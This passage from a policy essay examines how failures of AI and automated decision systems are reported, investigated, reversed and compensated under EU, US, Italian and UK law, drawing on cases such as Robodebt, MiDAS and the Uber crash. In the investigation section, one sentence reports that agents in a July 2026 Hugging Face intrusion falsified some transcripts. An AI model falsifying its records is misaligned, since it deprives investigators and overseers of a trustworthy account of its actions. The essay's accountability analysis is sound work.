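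Enforcement may remain weak after the duties begin. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. A regulator can later fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but only after someone finds a violation.

In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. He must usually give an offender 60 days to correct a violation, so a lender that never explained its refusals could wait for a warning, start sending explanations and pay nothing. He can skip the warning if the lender broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, but he needs staff to prove it. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the financial year in which the law takes effect, assuming it would need an extra two fifths of a full-time post.

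## Reporting, investigation and compensation after a failure

An attorney general with two fifths of one extra staff position to enforce a law will find few failures alone, so someone else has to report them. Someone then has to find out why the system failed, correct the decisions it got wrong and compensate the people who lost out as a result.

### Reporting

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

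The reports go to a national incident response team, which normally shares them with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with the response teams of other countries where the product is sold. In the 1980s no such channel existed for the Therac-25, and each hospital knew only about its own overdose. The duty to report covers products already on the market, even if the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A manufacturer that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Mondaq explains.

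Article 73 of the AI Act covers harm rather than security. The provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a copy of the law, lists the outcomes that count:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
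- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. That limit drops to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

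The reporting duty in Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It was due to apply from August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it by name, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for older systems also covers reporting. A credit-scoring model already on the market in November 2027 could cause a serious incident in 2030 without triggering Article 73, provided nobody had significantly changed its design. The Commission was due to give providers guidance on what to report by August 2025, but the final version had still not appeared in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

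Even when both laws apply in full, many of the failures in earlier sections would trigger neither:

| Failure | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals exploit a flaw in scoring software that a company sells | Report | Report if one of the listed harms follows |
| A lender's model keeps refusing reliable applicants after a recession | No report | Report only if the refusals breach fundamental-rights law |
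| A fixed-rule program averages people's incomes, as Robodebt's did | No report | No report, because the program is probably not AI |
| A fire stops an agency's own servers | No report | No report, because AI did not cause the harm |
| A clerk notices that the software counts wages twice before anyone loses money | No report | No report |

Other laws cover some of these cases. A bank must report a major outage under DORA, for example. But nobody has to report the clerk's discovery, although another agency may be using the same software without having noticed the problem.

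Regulators have a reason to keep the reporting duty narrow. The rent agency's software makes 100 mistakes on an ordinary day, and a regulator that received a report on each would soon stop reading them. It would be better to require a report when a single fault affects many decisions, even if no one has been harmed yet.

### Investigation without blame

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who should pay. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the regulator as well as airlines and manufacturers. The Board can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. It cannot fine anyone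 or write rules, but the Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Courts may not use the Board's conclusions in a suit for damages, which gives people less reason to hide what they know.

Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system for reporting near misses. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The clerk who spotted the double-counted wage has no equivalent system for reporting it.

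One NTSB road investigation shows what this method can find in an automated decision. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from crossings, and it kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The Board attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight. The criminal case covered only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, because prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. A company designing another self-driving car could learn far more from the Board's report than from the plea.

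Most AI failures have no such investigator. METR's inquiry into the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, depended on OpenAI's cooperation. AI also has no equivalent of the flight recorder, which stores the same measurements in every airliner and survives the crash. AI logs differ between products and belong to the company under investigation. In the July incident, the agents had also falsified some of the transcripts.

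Copying the aviation model would be difficult. There are few types of airliner and they rarely crash, while an AI investigator would have to choose among thousands of incidents in unrelated fields. The investigator could start with incidents in which one fault affected many people. Regulators may also fail to act on a good investigation. In November 2018, a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, investigators reported that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down while one of its sensors gave false readings. Regulators let the type keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

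### Reversing past decisions

An agency can stop faulty software in minutes, but decisions already made with it remain in force until someone finds and changes them. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, compares two governments' attempts to do this.

On 13 August 2020, students in England received A-level grades calculated by a statistical model after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the schools' own assessments. Four days later, the government let each student have whichever grade was higher. It could act this quickly because the exam regulator already held the schools' assessments. These assessments were generous, some more than others, but they gave every student a usable replacement grade without an individual appeal.

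Michigan had nothing comparable. For 22 months its MiDAS software decided without human review whether people had defrauded the state's unemployment scheme. It spread quarterly income evenly across weeks, much as Robodebt did across fortnights, and could treat an unanswered online questionnaire as proof of intent. The state restored human review of new cases in August 2015, but existing debts and wage deductions remained, and missed appeal deadlines still applied. The state's auditor reviewed about 22,000 cases that the agency had labelled as fraud and found that about 93% were not fraud. Michigan did not agree to a $20 million class action settlement until 2022.

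The best way to reverse a batch of decisions depends on the share that are wrong. If Michigan had cancelled all 22,000 findings at once, it would have cleared about 20,500 people wrongly accused and let off about 1,500 others. The same approach would waste most of the money at the rent agency, whose software refuses about 20,000 claims in 20 days. If 1,400 of those refusals are wrong, paying every refused claimant one month's rent of $800 would cost $16 million, of which only about $1.1 million would go to people who were wrongly refused. Reviewing the refusals by hand at 30 minutes each would take ten clerks six months.

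The agency could instead correct the fault, rerun every case and look only at those where the outcome changes. That might take a night, but only if it has kept the right records:

- the data as it stood on the day of each decision, because a tenant's income may have changed since
- the exact version and settings of the software, so that the rerun changes the fault and nothing else
- the names of everyone who received the result, such as a debt collector or a credit agency
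- some evidence from outside the system, such as the original payslips

Evidence from outside a system matters most when the failure also affects the system's own records. After the November 2008 election in Humboldt County, California, vote-counting software deleted 197 postal ballots and left no trace of them in its audit log. Volunteers found the discrepancy because they had independently scanned all of the roughly 60,000 paper ballots, and the county could correct its result because it still had those ballots.

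The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for investigating these failures. One woman in the Michigan litigation alleged that she learned of the finding against her more than a year after the software made it. By then a wrong decision may have cost someone her home, and rerunning the decision would not restore it.

### Compensation for a defective product

When an agency cannot undo a loss, the remaining remedy is compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and covers products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

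Suppose a company sells a controller that decides when to heat a house. The company learns of a security flaw in the controller but does not send out an update. One night in January, a criminal uses the flaw to switch off the heating in thousands of homes, and an elderly man goes to hospital with hypothermia.

The controller is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The company could usually defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. The criminal's part in the harm does not reduce the compensation the company owes the man, but the man's own fault might, for example if he had ignored an update.

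He still has to prove his case, and he cannot read the company's code. Once his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the controller obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

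A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. It might try this when a learned model fails in a way nobody had seen before. The defence should not work for prompt injection, which has been public knowledge for years.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even data the owner also uses privately. Companies cannot claim, so a business whose records a coding agent deleted would have to rely on its contract. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) points out, and that rules out most wrong decisions about credit, jobs and benefits. If the tenant develops depression after her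 eviction, she may have a claim, because medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury. But she would have to persuade a court that a wrong score made the software unsafe, which courts have not yet considered under the new directive.

She may be able to claim compensation under other laws. The GDPR, for example, gives people a right to compensation, including for financial loss, if an organisation breaks the regulation's rules on automated decisions. But she would have to prove the breach and the loss without the directive's presumptions.

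### Italy, the UK and the European Parliament

Italy has made part of that proof easier. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, lets a court order a company to hand over an AI system's logs, risk documents and details of human oversight. If the company refuses without good reason, the court can accept the claimant's version of the facts. According to Mondaq, the court also presumes that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage the claimant attributes to it, unless the company proves otherwise. The decree creates no new strict liability, so the claimant still needs a ground for suing, such as negligence or breach of contract.

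These rules cover more than physical harm, so they could help an Italian borrower who is denied a mortgage because of a faulty credit score. For now, the logs would help her more than the presumption, because most of the AI Act duties that a lender or its supplier might breach do not apply until December 2027. The decree also makes it a crime to intentionally omit required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if doing so endangers life or safety. This should make managers more careful, although intent is hard to prove.

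The UK is still deciding whether to hold software makers strictly liable. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products. It runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. In the meantime, British companies that sell to EU consumers are subject to the directive.

Members of the European Parliament disagree over whether a new law should cover what the directive leaves out. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared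 harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new directive already covers software that injures someone or burns down a house. Kokalari's answer has a larger flaw, because when regulators fine a company under the AI Act, the money does not go to the person it harmed. A new law would add most if it covered financial loss and discrimination, where claimants have the least help.

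### Insurers' exclusions

A court award is worth little if the company cannot pay it. Companies normally insure against such awards, but in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

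Insurers' caution makes sense where one model serves thousands of customers, since a single fault could produce all the claims at once. But it leaves gaps in coverage that a deployer may not notice. A lender could hold a general liability policy that excludes AI and a cyber policy that pays only for attacks, and be uninsured when its model gets worse.

Under Italy's decree, a victim can ask the company for details of its insurance, which it must supply within 30 days, and then sue the insurer directly. The insurer can raise any defence in the policy that predates the incident, so an AI exclusion could presumably defeat the claim. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent.

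### Does liability deter when causes are mixed?

Return to the heating controller. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that does €20 million of harm, so the expected harm is €1 million a year. The manufacturer can prevent it by spending €400,000 a year on security. It will do so, if money is its only concern, when

expected harm × share of the harm it ends up paying for > cost of prevention

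| Situation | Manufacturer's expected cost without the security work | Does prevention pay? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | €1,000,000 | Yes |
| The court splits the harm equally between manufacturer, installer and criminal | €333,000 | No |
| Victims of only 30% of the harm claim and win | €300,000 | No |
| It pays for all the harm, but has only €5 million and no insurance | €250,000 | No |

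The directive deals well with the second row. The manufacturer owes the victims the full amount even though a criminal also caused the harm, and it is unlikely to recover anything from the criminal. It may be able to recover part of that amount from a careless installer under national law, which gives the installer a reason to take care as well.

The problem in the third row is harder to fix. In this example, liability works only if victims recover at least 40% of the harm. People who never learn that software contributed to their loss will not claim. Even after a Royal Commission, fewer than a third of the people with unlawful Robodebt debts registered for the second settlement. Published incident reports could raise the share of harm that victims recover. In the last row, insurance would help if the insurer charged lower premiums to manufacturers that did the security work. An AI exclusion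 would remove that incentive.

If a natural disaster such as a storm cuts the power and the controller then fails to restart the heating, the man has a claim only if people are entitled to expect a controller to restart by itself. A safety standard that required this would settle the question in his favour. Without one, he and the manufacturer would argue over what counts as a reasonable fallback.

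In medicine, where illness and treatment also combine to cause harm, a 2020 review of 37 studies by Michelle Mello and three colleagues found that a greater risk of being sued for malpractice was generally not associated with better care. Software makers may respond more strongly to the risk of lawsuits, because a manufacturer can remove a flaw from every controller with one update, while a doctor has to avoid each mistake separately. But a public agency that writes its own benefits software sells no product and has no competitors, and taxpayers fund any compensation. For such an agency, a duty to report faults and reopen old cases would probably do more than the threat of a lawsuit.
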